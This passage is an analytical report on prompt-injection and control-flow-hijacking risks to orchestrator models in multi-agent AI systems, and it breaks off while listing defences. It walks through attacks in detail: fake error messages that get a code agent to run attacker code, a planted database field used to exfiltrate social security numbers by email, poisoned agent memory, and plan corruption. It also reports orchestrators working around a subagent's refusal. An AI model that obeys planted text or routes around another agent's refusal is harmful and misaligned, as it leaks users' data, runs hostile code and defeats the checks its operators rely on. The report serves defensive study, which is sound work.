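# Security and Alignment Risks of the Orchestrator in Multi-Agent AI Systems

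## What an orchestrator does and why its position matters

A multi-agent AI system divides one task among several language-model agents. In many of these systems, one model, the orchestrator, plans the task, delegates its parts to other agents or tools, and combines the results. Companies have built this pattern into coding assistants, research tools, and office software. The orchestrator's security and alignment risks matter because the user's goal, the other agents' reports, and the instructions those agents carry out all pass through it. If it misunderstands the goal or a report, or gives a wrong instruction, the other agents can carry the mistake forward even when they work as designed.

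### Agents, tools and context

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). A tool is a function that ordinary software runs at the model's request, such as a web search or a database query. The model writes the request, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model working in this cycle. *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a commentary on that company's research system, quotes the company's definition of agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

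A model's context is the text it works from at any moment. It includes the user's messages, the results of earlier tool calls, and a system prompt, where the developer sets the agent's role and rules. A subagent is a model instance that receives a task from the orchestrator, usually with its own tools and context. The agent framework is the ordinary software that runs the agents, passes messages between them, and is meant to enforce their permissions. The natural baseline for a multi-agent system is a single agent that has all the tools and does the whole task itself.

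Some authors use "orchestrator" for ordinary control software. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it for a component that converts a model's language output into API calls, which are requests that other programs can execute. In this report, "orchestrator" always means the model, and that component is part of the agent framework. The distinction matters for security because ordinary code applies a permission rule the same way whatever the surrounding text, while whether a model follows a rule in its system prompt can depend on everything else in its context.

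### One request through a small system

Suppose a company keeps its staff records in a database and lets employees ask about them in plain English. A database agent can query the records, and an email agent can send messages. The orchestrator can do neither directly; its only tools are these two subagents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) built and tested such a system. One table, listing employees and their departments, was public. Another held employees' social security numbers and was private, so the database agent could read it only for users with the right privilege. The system prompt instructed the orchestrator to plan, delegate and integrate.

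Now a user asks the system to find out which department Mark works in and to email the answer to Dana in payroll.

1. The orchestrator plans. The request has two parts, and the email has to wait for the lookup.
2. It asks the database agent which department the employee Mark works in. The database agent translates the question into a database query, gets back one field, "Sales", and reports that Mark works in Sales.
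3. The orchestrator reads the report. It could ask again if the answer were unclear, say because the company employs two Marks. Here it accepts the answer and picks the email agent to act next.
4. It writes a second instruction, with Dana's address and the message to send. The email agent sends the message and returns a confirmation.
5. The orchestrator tells the user that Mark works in Sales and that Dana has the email.

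This example involves no attack. The word "Sales" moves from a database field into a report, then into a new instruction, and then into an email, and three models handle it along the way. The email agent receives it as part of an instruction from the orchestrator. Nothing shows that the word came from a field somebody filled in, which is where attacks on this system start.

### What only the orchestrator has

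In the design that Naik and colleagues tested, each subagent works without knowledge of the others, and only the orchestrator has a view of the whole system. They see this as a benefit because a compromised subagent lacks the information to do much damage beyond its own job, but also as a drawback because the system has a single point of control that must stay reliable.

The orchestrator chooses which agent acts next. In the example, the model read a report and then chose to call the email agent after the database agent; no rule required that order. A different report could have led to a different choice.

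The orchestrator also writes the instructions for every subtask, and a subagent has little other information to work from. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. It gets its own system prompt, some project settings, and the prompt its parent writes, but none of the parent's conversation or tool results. If the orchestrator had asked for everyone's department instead of Mark's, the database agent could not have checked that against the original request.

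The subagent likewise sends only its final message back to the orchestrator, and the searches and files behind that message stay in the subagent's own context. The orchestrator therefore has to decide whether to believe a report, usually without seeing the evidence for it. An orchestrator that never reads the raw web page is less exposed to anything malicious planted there, but it is also less able to notice when the subagent's summary is wrong.

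*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) breaks the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. In a curated pool of 84 papers and systems as of May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains a model to decide when to stop.

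### Why developers delegate

One reason to delegate work to subagents is limited context. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes two problems that grow as a session gets longer, "context pollution", where logs and notes bury useful information, and "context rot", where performance degrades as less relevant detail accumulates. Subagents do the work that produces this detail in separate contexts, leaving the main agent with the requirements, decisions and summaries.

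An orchestrator can also have subagents work in parallel. According to Willison's report of Anthropic's June 2025 account, the company's research system starts three to five subagents at once, which together with parallel tool calls cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. With Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But Anthropic found that multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while agents in general used about 4 times as many. The multi-agent system probably used several times as much computation as the single agent, so we can't tell how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing the work.

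Developers also use subagents to save money. The documentation page *Sub-agents* for OpenClaw, an agent that people run through chat applications, recommends a cheaper model for subagents on heavy or repetitive tasks and a better one for the main agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives similar advice for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and adds a safety reason for using subagents, which is that a developer can restrict the tools each one holds. As a result of this cost saving, a strong model often acts on a weaker model's reports.

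The products differ in who decides to delegate. Claude Code matches the task against a short description of each subagent and delegates by itself. OpenAI made subagents generally available in its coding agent Codex in March 2026, and Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* called them very similar to Claude Code's. At first, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. According to newer documentation, Codex can also follow delegation instructions in a project's files, and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's general work agent, can delegate unprompted at its highest setting, Ultra. The number of subagents can also be large, with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.6, reporting up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps in one run. Zhang treats these figures as the company's own and not as independently reproduced.

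### Star, chain and mesh

The staff-records example has a star layout, in which every message goes to or from the orchestrator. In a chain, agents work in a fixed sequence, so the database agent would hand its result straight to the email agent. In a mesh, agents message one another directly.

A star with one orchestrator and ten subagents has ten channels to monitor, compared with 55 if all eleven agents can message each other. Because all traffic in a star passes through the orchestrator, a defender can inspect it in one place, but an attacker can also focus on capturing that one model. In a chain, the developer fixes the order of the agents in advance, so planted text has fewer ways to redirect the work, although a false statement can still pass from one agent to the next.

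Real products mix these layouts. OpenClaw can place an orchestrator between the main agent and a set of workers, though this nesting is off by default. Each level receives results only from the level directly below, so the layout is a tree of stars. In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent with a message-sending tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session, which moves the layout from a star towards a mesh.

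### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that neither the developer nor the user gave it. The attack is direct when the attacker types into the system as a user would. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and plants the instructions in content the model reads while working, such as a web page, file or database field. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

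Database engineers solved a similar problem years ago with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data so that the database engine cannot execute the data. David C explains that a language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and only predicts the next token. Developers can lower the odds that an attack works by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking outside text as data, but David C doubts that anything will bring the odds to zero.

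An orchestrator can fail in a way that computer security already calls the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had that permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

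Every part of the system had followed its rules. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", its user's and its own, without being able to specify which it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

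An orchestrator is a deputy of this kind. It uses permissions from the user and the developer to act on text that may come from someone neither of them trusts. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what the system can do, since they cannot count on keeping malicious text out.

### What an attack success rate measures

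Researchers usually report how vulnerable a system is as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal that the study defines. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Their evidence comes mostly from studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). Researchers fail to meet the first condition when they compare a study that counts single attempts with one that counts the best of many. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a success rate of 1%, but if the evaluator makes a hundred independent tries and counts any success, the same attack scores about 63%.

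Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached the attacker's specified address, so a leak to a wrong address counted as a failure. They also warn against treating low rates as safe. They calculate that a rate of 1 in 500 could leak sensitive data within five days at a company of 100 people, which implies one exposed query per person per day.

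### Four separate questions

To call the orchestrator the weak point of a system is to answer four questions at once, and the answers need not agree.

1. How often does bad input reach it? Bad input includes planted instructions, but also a subagent's honest mistakes and a muddled request from the user. In the example, much depends on who can write to the staff table and how much of a field the database agent copies into its report.
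2. How often does it yield? Attack success rates bear mainly on this, and the answer has changed quickly from one generation of models to the next.
3. What can it then do? That depends on its effective authority, everything it can cause to happen through its own tools or through agents it can call. The orchestrator in the example has no email tool, yet it can have an email sent.
4. Who would notice? Each subagent handles one harmless-looking piece. The user may not see the pieces at all: the system prompt that Naik and colleagues wrote asks for a polished final answer and not the raw reports.

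The rate of successful attacks depends on exposure, meaning how often planted text reaches the orchestrator, multiplied by how often the orchestrator obeys it. Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests a day, 2% of them bring planted text to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator obeys it 1% of the time. That makes one successful attack every five days on average. The orchestrator's permissions determine how much damage an attack can do, and monitoring determines how long the attacks continue. An experimenter who plants the attack where the orchestrator is certain to read it sets exposure to 100%, so the measured success rate is little guide to how often a deployed system would encounter such text. Developers can also address each of these factors separately. A more resistant model obeys planted text less often, while restricting an email agent to addresses inside the company limits the damage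 whichever model is in charge.

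## How text planted in one component takes over the orchestrator

An orchestrator uses subagents' reports to decide which agent acts next, so anyone who can influence a report can influence the decision. In control-flow hijacking, an attacker uses this to change which agent or tool the system calls. The attacker only has to plant text where a subagent will read it, and the subagent passes it to the orchestrator in its report.

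### A false error message

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how far such an attack can go. An assistant might have one subagent that reads files and another that writes and runs code, and a user might ask it to summarize a document from an outside source.

1. The orchestrator asks the file agent to open the document and report what is in it.
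2. The attacker has made the document look like an error message, in which the contents are unavailable until somebody runs a certain piece of code.
3. The file agent reports that it could not get at the contents and passes on the supposed remedy.
4. The orchestrator treats this as a failed step. The file agent can't run code but the code agent can, so the orchestrator asks the code agent to apply the remedy.
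5. The code agent gets a request from the orchestrator, as it does for all its work, and runs the attacker's code on the user's machine.

The file agent could only read files, so even an attacker who fully controlled it could not have used it to run a program. The orchestrator acted as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The attacker got a program to run because the orchestrator could call an agent able to run programs and had a reason to call it.

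The orchestrator's original plan was sound, but the false report made it add a step. Developers want an orchestrator to add steps when it runs into problems, because real files are sometimes damaged or in a format that needs converting, and running some code is often the right response. An orchestrator that ignored every reported error would resist this attack, but it would also give up on many ordinary tasks.

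### Data and status information

Triedman and colleagues trace the attack to a confusion between data and metadata. The data are the contents of the document the user wants summarised. The metadata, or status information, describe how the work is going, such as whether the file opened, whether a step failed and what the agent needs in order to continue. An orchestrator uses data to write its answer and status information to choose its next move, so an attacker who can pass off data as status information can influence that choice.

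Ordinary software usually keeps the status of a request separate from the content it returns. When a browser requests a page, the server sends a numeric status code outside the page itself. Anyone can publish a page that says "404 not found", but the browser will still register a successful request because it takes the status from the code, not the text. The software that fetches a file or page for an agent also registers whether the fetch succeeded, and in the example it registered that the document opened normally. But the file agent then writes its report in prose, where "I could not read the file" looks the same whether the file failed to open or opened normally and contained a fake error.

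The subagent therefore need not be hijacked. In the example, the file agent stays on its task and takes no harmful action. It reads a document that looks like an error message and reports an error. This mistaken report becomes dangerous only when the orchestrator acts on it. A developer who tested the file agent alone would find nothing wrong, and an agent that reported documents more faithfully might pass on more of the planted text.

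Developers train models to be suspicious of instructions that appear in the middle of a web page. But planted text can reach the orchestrator as a report from its own subagent that a step has failed, with a suggested fix, and the orchestrator is supposed to act on such reports.

### What Triedman and colleagues measured

They ran the attack on three agent frameworks already in use: Microsoft's AutoGen and the open-source projects CrewAI and MetaGPT. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5. An attempt counted as a success when the system executed the attacker's code. When the false error was on a web page, average success rates ranged from 45% to 64%.

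In the same experiments, ordinary injections, where the planted text orders the system to do something, almost never succeeded. The models, the permissions and the harm were the same, so the wording of the planted text made most of the difference. An ordinary injection test can therefore miss this vulnerability. These models would have passed one, but systems built from them ran hostile code about half the time.

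The averages hide large differences between combinations of model and framework, and some combinations reached 100%. One of these was GPT-4o mini in AutoGen's round-robin arrangement, where the agents share a conversation and take turns in a fixed order. No model chooses who goes next in this arrangement, so the attack does not always depend on capturing an orchestrator. The code agent gets its turn regardless, and by then the false error is already in the conversation. A fixed order prevents the attacker from redirecting the work, but it gives little protection if it already includes an agent that can run code and that reads the others' messages.

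### When a subagent refuses

Triedman and colleagues document runs in which a subagent refused to follow the planted text, but the system worked around the refusal and ran the code.

In a single-agent system, a refusal normally ends the matter, because the model that refuses is the one that would have to act. In a multi-agent system, a subagent's refusal reaches the orchestrator as a message that looks much like any other report of a failed step. An orchestrator instructed to finish the task can then try to work around the refusal as it would a damaged file, even if the subagent was right to refuse. It can rephrase the request or give the job to an agent that doesn't know about the objection.

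A developer can't assume that a multi-agent system will refuse at least as often as its individual models do. A refusal stated in one agent's report doesn't bind the other agents unless something enforces it.

### Trust between agents in the Trail of Bits demonstrations

The security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit, another agent framework, and published working examples in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* in July 2025. It gives no success rates, so the examples show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work. They are useful mainly because each one breaks a different assumption about where trust comes from.

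The basic example has an orchestrator, a web agent and a code agent. The user asks for a summary of a page, and the page leads the web agent to hand the work to the code agent, which runs the attacker's code. The web agent can do this directly because Google's framework gives agents a tool for transferring control, so after the first delegation the attack needs no further decision from the orchestrator. A diagram of the system would show each subagent connected only to the orchestrator, but the tool also connects the subagents to each other. A developer who inspected only the orchestrator's decisions would miss the web agent's decision to transfer control.

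In another example, the attack does no harm until a later request. The web agent can store the user's preferences. It visits a page where the attacker has written a fake preference, that any code found on a website should go straight to the code agent without confirmation, and saves it as if the user had asked for it. Later the user asks about a page on birds that contains some code, and the web agent sends the code off to run because its memory holds what looks like the user's own preference.

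In a variation, the web agent loads medical records between those two visits. The page on birds contains unfinished code. The web agent completes it using the records, and the code agent runs it and sends the data out. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what running code can damage, would not by itself prevent this if the code can still reach the internet.

Trail of Bits also built a system whose web agent could call a model to check incoming web content for attacks. The attacker put the text in the last part of a web address, which the user pasted into the conversation. The check missed the text because it covered only content from the web. Trail of Bits concludes that checks belong in the workflow around the agents rather than in any one agent, since a manipulated agent can also misreport whether a check took place.

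Trail of Bits writes that adding more agents typically multiplies uncertainty instead of adding robustness. That is plausible for agents that trust one another's output without checking it, but the post's handful of demonstrations can't establish it, and the one experiment here that varied the number of agents gave mixed results.

### OMNI-LEAK: getting past access control

That experiment is part of OMNI-LEAK, the attack that Naik and colleagues ran on the staff-records system. The attacker wants the social security numbers in the private table but has no privileges. When the database agent works for such a user, it has no indication that the table exists, so the attacker can't get the numbers by tricking the system in conversation.

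The attacker therefore needs a privileged user to set off the theft unknowingly. The attacker writes the attack in the public table's free-text field for the department name. Naik and colleagues do not specify how the text gets into the table, since that varies by company. A junior employee might be able to edit the table, or a customer might file a complaint that the company's software copies into a database automatically.

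The attacker then waits until someone with privileges asks a routine question about departments. The database agent, working with that person's permissions, reads the planted field and follows its instructions, fetching the social security numbers from the private table. Its report to the orchestrator contains the numbers and an instruction to forward them to an outside address. The orchestrator treats the forwarding as part of the job and has the email agent send the message.

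The access rule correctly allowed the read because the user had the right to see the private table. But no rule checked whether the user wanted the table read, and none applied to the numbers by the time they reached the email agent.

Unlike the false error message, OMNI-LEAK works only if the subagent falls for the attack. If the database agent ignores the planted text, it never fetches the numbers and the orchestrator has nothing to leak. This makes the attack harder, because two models must go wrong in sequence, with the orchestrator leaking what the database agent fetched. It also raises the question of which model matters more.

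### Results for five models

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks. Some presented the theft as a condition for continuing with the request, similar to the false error message. Others used the language of compliance and audits, or demanded that every answer follow a fixed format that included the stolen data. One attack combined all these approaches. Each attack had two versions, depending on whether the attacker knew the names of the private table and its columns. They tested five models, running each version ten times for every combination of five user questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

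GPT-4.1 mini was the easiest to attack, leaking in up to 1 in 4 runs when the attacker knew the table names and up to 1 in 7 when the attacker did not. The worst rates were 1 in 9 and 1 in 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1 in 17 and 1 in 34 for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked, and in the logs it often identified the planted text as suspicious. Zero leaks in 3,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,000 (95% bound, assuming independent runs).

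The leak rate was about the same whatever the size of the database. Each successful theft took every social security number the company had stored there, from five in the smallest database to 100 in the largest.

The planted text caused wrong answers far more often than data leaks. On the medium-sized database with known table names, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of questions correctly without an attack and 63.4% with one, but it leaked data in only about 6% of runs. The o4-mini system fell from 100% to 78.2% on the largest database without leaking any data. Naik and colleagues point out that these wrong answers could make an attack easier to notice. That would depend on whether an employee who gets a strange answer about departments reports it or just asks again, which gives the attacker another try.

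The attack was in the department field, and all five test questions were about departments, so the rates don't account for how often a real company's queries would involve that field.

### How rare leaks add up

A planted entry stays in place after the attacker writes it, so every later query that reads it is another attempt that takes no further work. If each such query independently causes a leak with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

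A single success in one 500-run cell of the experiment is a rate of 1 in 500. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak passes 50% after 347 queries, is about 63% after 500 (1 − (499/500)^500), and reaches 95% after about 1,500. At GPT-4.1's worst rate of 1 in 17, it passes 50% after 12 queries. A company with a few hundred staff could send 12 queries in a morning, if their questions happened to touch the planted field.

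The averages also slightly understate the risk, because they cover all ten attacks and a real attacker only needs the best one. On the largest database, with known table names, GPT-4.1 leaked in 1 run in 18 on average, but in 1 run in 9 under the combined attack and never under the fixed-format attacks. An attacker who can test texts on a copy of the system beforehand will plant something like the combined attack. On the other hand, the formula does not account for the chance that the spoiled answers might lead staff to find and remove the entry in the meantime.

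### Does an orchestrator make the database agent easier to attack?

Naik and colleagues also compared two smaller systems without the email agent. In one, the user talks directly to the database agent, and in the other, an orchestrator stands between them. Since neither system could email the data out, the attacker instead aimed to copy the private data into the public table. The table below gives the range across the three databases.

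| Model | Alone, table names unknown | Under an orchestrator, names unknown | Alone, names known | Under an orchestrator, names known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 in 12 to 1 in 42 | 1 in 8 to 1 in 13 | 1 in 6 to 1 in 7 | 1 in 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 167 to 1 in 250 | 1 in 42 to 1 in 63 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 12 | 1 in 8 to 1 in 10 |
| o4-mini | 1 in 250 or none | 1 in 225 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 42 to 1 in 84 | 1 in 16 to 1 in 100 |
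| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 1 in 78 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 15 | 1 in 9 to 1 in 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 23 to 1 in 39 | 1 in 24 to 1 in 62 | 1 in 3 to 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 to 1 in 4 |

When the attacker did not know the table names, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded roughly three to five times as often under an orchestrator. Attacks on GPT-4.1 mini also succeeded more often, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from no successful attacks to a few. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to attack. Too few attacks on o4-mini succeeded to support a conclusion. When the attacker knew the table names, the orchestrator made only a small difference for most models.

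Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the table names adds little protection, which is fair for their full system with the email agent. But when the database agent worked alone, hiding the names cut the rate for GPT-4.1 from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 200, and adding an orchestrator undid a good part of that protection. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the orchestrator follows up. If the database agent reports that something is blocking the request, the orchestrator can send a new instruction to resolve it, and the database agent has every reason to obey the orchestrator.

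Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked private data by email, but it copied such data into the public table in about 1 run in 10 when the attacker knew the names. The email and table attacks used nearly the same wording and persuasion. Naik and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to recognise phishing, so that a suspicious email address made it more cautious. If so, its resistance depended on recognising phishing and would have been much weaker against an attacker who had another way of getting the data out.

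The experiment isolates the effect of putting one more model between the user and an agent that reads planted text. A developer choosing between designs would want a slightly different comparison, because the lone database agent has only the database tools. A true single-agent baseline would also have the email tool and could leak by email on its own.

Adding subagents did not consistently increase leaks. Naik and colleagues added a report-writing agent and a calendar agent to the full system and ran the same attacks. The leak rate barely changed for GPT-4.1 mini. When the attacker did not know the names, GPT-4.1's rate fell on the smallest database and rose on the other two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked about half as often. The extra agents had no part in the theft, so perhaps they did little beyond giving the orchestrator other things to do.

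### Swapping the strong and the weak model

To find out which position matters more, Naik and colleagues built systems that combined the most resistant model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, with the least resistant, GPT-4.1 mini.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, attacks in which the attacker knew the table names succeeded in 1 run in 84 on the smallest database, never on the medium one, and in 1 run in 250 on the largest. Attacks never succeeded when the attacker didn't know the names. The weak orchestrator could rarely do harm because the database agent rarely fetched the numbers.

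In the reverse setup, Claude Sonnet 4 directed subagents running on GPT-4.1 mini. Attacks with known names succeeded in 1 in 14 to 1 in 16 runs, compared with 1 in 4 to 1 in 6 when GPT-4.1 mini held every role, so the stronger orchestrator stopped perhaps two thirds of those leaks. Attacks with unknown names succeeded in 1 in 6 to 1 in 9 runs, about as often as when GPT-4.1 mini held every role.

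Claude Sonnet 4 had detected these attacks when it processed the planted text directly. In the mixed arrangement, it was the orchestrator and received a paraphrase from its subagent, GPT-4.1 mini. The paraphrase kept the attacker's instruction but dropped the odd phrasing and false urgency, so it no longer looked like an attack.

A resistant subagent reduces the number of attacks that reach the orchestrator, while a weak one can also increase the share that the orchestrator obeys. Resistance therefore matters more in the subagent than in the orchestrator in this system. Naik and colleagues are rightly cautious about this result, since they tested only one pair of models and one kind of theft. Using the weaker model as the subagent saves developers money, but it is the less safe arrangement.

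### What newer measurements change

All these models are old by late 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, and the five models in OMNI-LEAK date from 2025, so 45–64% and 1 in 17 are not reliable estimates of the rate for a system built today.

Some newer models are far more resistant to ordinary planted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran models without any added defence on MultiAgentDojo, a set of tests with an orchestrator and several subagents. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5.

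Newer models are not always safer, however. In the tests of *INFUSE* (2026), which cover agents in general, attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. Success also depends on where the attacker plants the text. *LivePI* (2026) reports success rates of 2% to 20% for text in emails, while text in a group chat worked against every model in the study. Agents expect requests from colleagues in a group chat, so this attack seems similar to the false error message.

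Fixed tests also miss attacks that a determined person can find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, and they kept revising their texts, so these rates shouldn't be used in the formula for one planted entry that many queries touch. They do suggest that a 0% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark partly reflects which attacks it includes.

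That caution applies especially to control-flow hijacking. GPT-4o already resisted ordinary injections in experiments from early 2025, but in the same experiments false error messages got systems to run hostile code. A low success rate for planted commands is therefore weak evidence that a system will resist planted reports. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, November 2026) found the same difference in current coding products, which resisted explicit planted instructions but accepted forged records that weaker subagents had passed on.

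## What happens when the plan itself is wrong

In the attacks described so far, the orchestrator began with a sound plan, and a planted report made it add or change a step. Planted text that reaches the orchestrator while it is still planning can do more damage, because every subagent then works towards the wrong goal. Orchestrators also write bad plans when nobody is attacking them, and subagents carry those out just as faithfully.

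### From one step to eight

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) measures an attack's reach as the share of a plan's subtasks that it changes. Suppose the plan for a financial report has eight subtasks. Corrupting one tool result directly changes at most one of them, a share of 1/8, while convincing the orchestrator that the user wanted a different report can change all eight, a share of 1.

The limit of 1/8 covers only direct effects. If step 6 uses the figures from step 5, bad figures spoil both steps. If the orchestrator revises its plan after each report, one bad result can also lead it to a new plan, as the false error messages did. Even so, a subagent might notice a bad figure, but it has little chance of noticing a bad plan because it sees only its own instruction, which may look reasonable.

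Wang's measure can also understate an attack. The formal definition compares the two plans position by position, but the experiments use edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one plan into the other) divided by the length of the longer plan. If an attacker inserts one step at the front of an eight-step plan, a comparison by position counts every original step as changed, because each has moved down a place. Edit distance counts one change in nine, or 0.11, even though the inserted step could be the whole attack.

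### What PlanFlip tested

Wang's system has a planner that does the orchestrator's planning, an executor that carries out the steps, and a checker that compares the plan and its results with the user's goal. The same model does all three jobs. Wang tested nine models in 3,479 episodes across four tasks: a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan. The attacks replaced the goal, changed the order of priorities, supplied false facts or gave the planner a different role. In each case, the planted text looked like a tool's output or a retrieved document. The tools were simulated, so no attack caused real damage.

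GPT-5 had the highest reported attack success rate, at 68%, followed by Qwen-Plus at 57%. The rate was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and exactly zero for DeepSeek-R1. Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable because they comply more readily with text that sounds authoritative.

### Does capability raise vulnerability?

Wang counts an attack as successful when the checker reports that the plan has drifted from the goal or become unsafe. The 68% is therefore the share of attacked runs in which GPT-5, as checker, flagged the plan, and in those runs a real system would have had a warning. If an attack rewrote the plan and the checker missed it, the run counts as a failed attack. A high rate could mean that the planner is easily misled or that the checker is good at detecting changes, and Wang's design can't separate the two because one model plays both roles.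 A low rate doesn't show that the planner resists attacks, because a checker built on the same model may miss the change.

The checker also flags plans that nobody attacked. GPT-5 flagged 52% of its own unattacked travel plans, and about 18% on average across the four tasks.

The share of changed steps doesn't depend on the checker, but it needs a baseline, because a model asked twice for a plan will usually write somewhat different ones. Wang's appendix includes unattacked runs. The table gives simple averages across the tasks and attacks.

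| Model | Share of plan changed, no attack | Share of plan changed, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Grok-3 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Excluding DeepSeek-R1, attacks added the least to ordinary variation for o1 and GPT-5 (about 0.2 each) and the most for Llama 4 Maverick (about 0.6). If anything, this suggests the opposite of Wang's claim.

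It doesn't show that GPT-5 is safe, though, because a small change can be harmful. On the financial report, GPT-5's share was 0.35 under the attack on priorities and 0.34 with no attack, but the checker objected in 69% of the attacked runs, compared with 17% without the attack. The attack probably changed those plans in a way that counting steps doesn't detect.

Wang credits DeepSeek-R1's resistance to its explicit reasoning, but the model's plans showed no variation even without an attack, while every other model's did. Perhaps the system recorded some default output each time, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. One of Wang's proposed defences compares the plan with one written by a different model, and it flagged every attacked DeepSeek-R1 plan. Wang reports this as a detection rate of 100%, but it looks more like a false alarm rate of 100%, because none of those plans had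 changed.

PlanFlip supports the claim that one piece of text can redirect a whole plan on most of the models tested, but it doesn't support the claim about capability. Testing that claim would require a single judge, separate from all nine models, to check each plan for the attacker's goal, with unattacked plans mixed in. Wang's suggestion that concrete tasks are safer is also doubtful, since travel planning was the most resistant task for Qwen-Plus and the least resistant for GPT-5.

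### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

PlanFlip attacks only the planner, whereas *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compares attacks on the orchestrator with attacks on other agents. In the system it studies, an orchestrator directs five agents to analyse financial documents. The agents handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy tried 50 attack texts on each of 14 routes and counted an attack as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope.

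| Where the attack enters | Routes | Success with prompt rules only | Success with four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The most successful attack route was a poisoned document, which worked 48% of the time. The three attacks on coordination sent tasks to the wrong agent (32%), corrupted the combined result (28%) or kept the orchestrator from stopping (24%). Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and for each route reported the highest rate among the three models. They also kept rewriting attack texts that failed. The rates are therefore near the worst case for 2024 models, and we can infer little from them about current ones.

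Eight of the routes target only the orchestrator, and these succeeded 24% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the other six. Paul and Nandy write that attacks on coordination have the highest impact per success because they turn one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system. That fits the argument about plans, but they didn't measure impact. At these success rates, a successful attack on the orchestrator would have to do about 1.7 times as much damage as a successful attack by another route to cause the same average damage per attempt. A corrupted plan could easily do that in some systems. In others, a code agent with access to the production database might do the most damage, even if the orchestrator isn't compromised.

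They then added four defences:

1. Each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Used alone, this cut the success of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%.
2. A filter at every agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and looks for instructions inside data. It cut attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%.
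3. Ordinary software restricts each agent to the tools its role requires. This stopped every attempt in the tests to run a forbidden tool, but attacks on coordination still succeeded 16% of the time.
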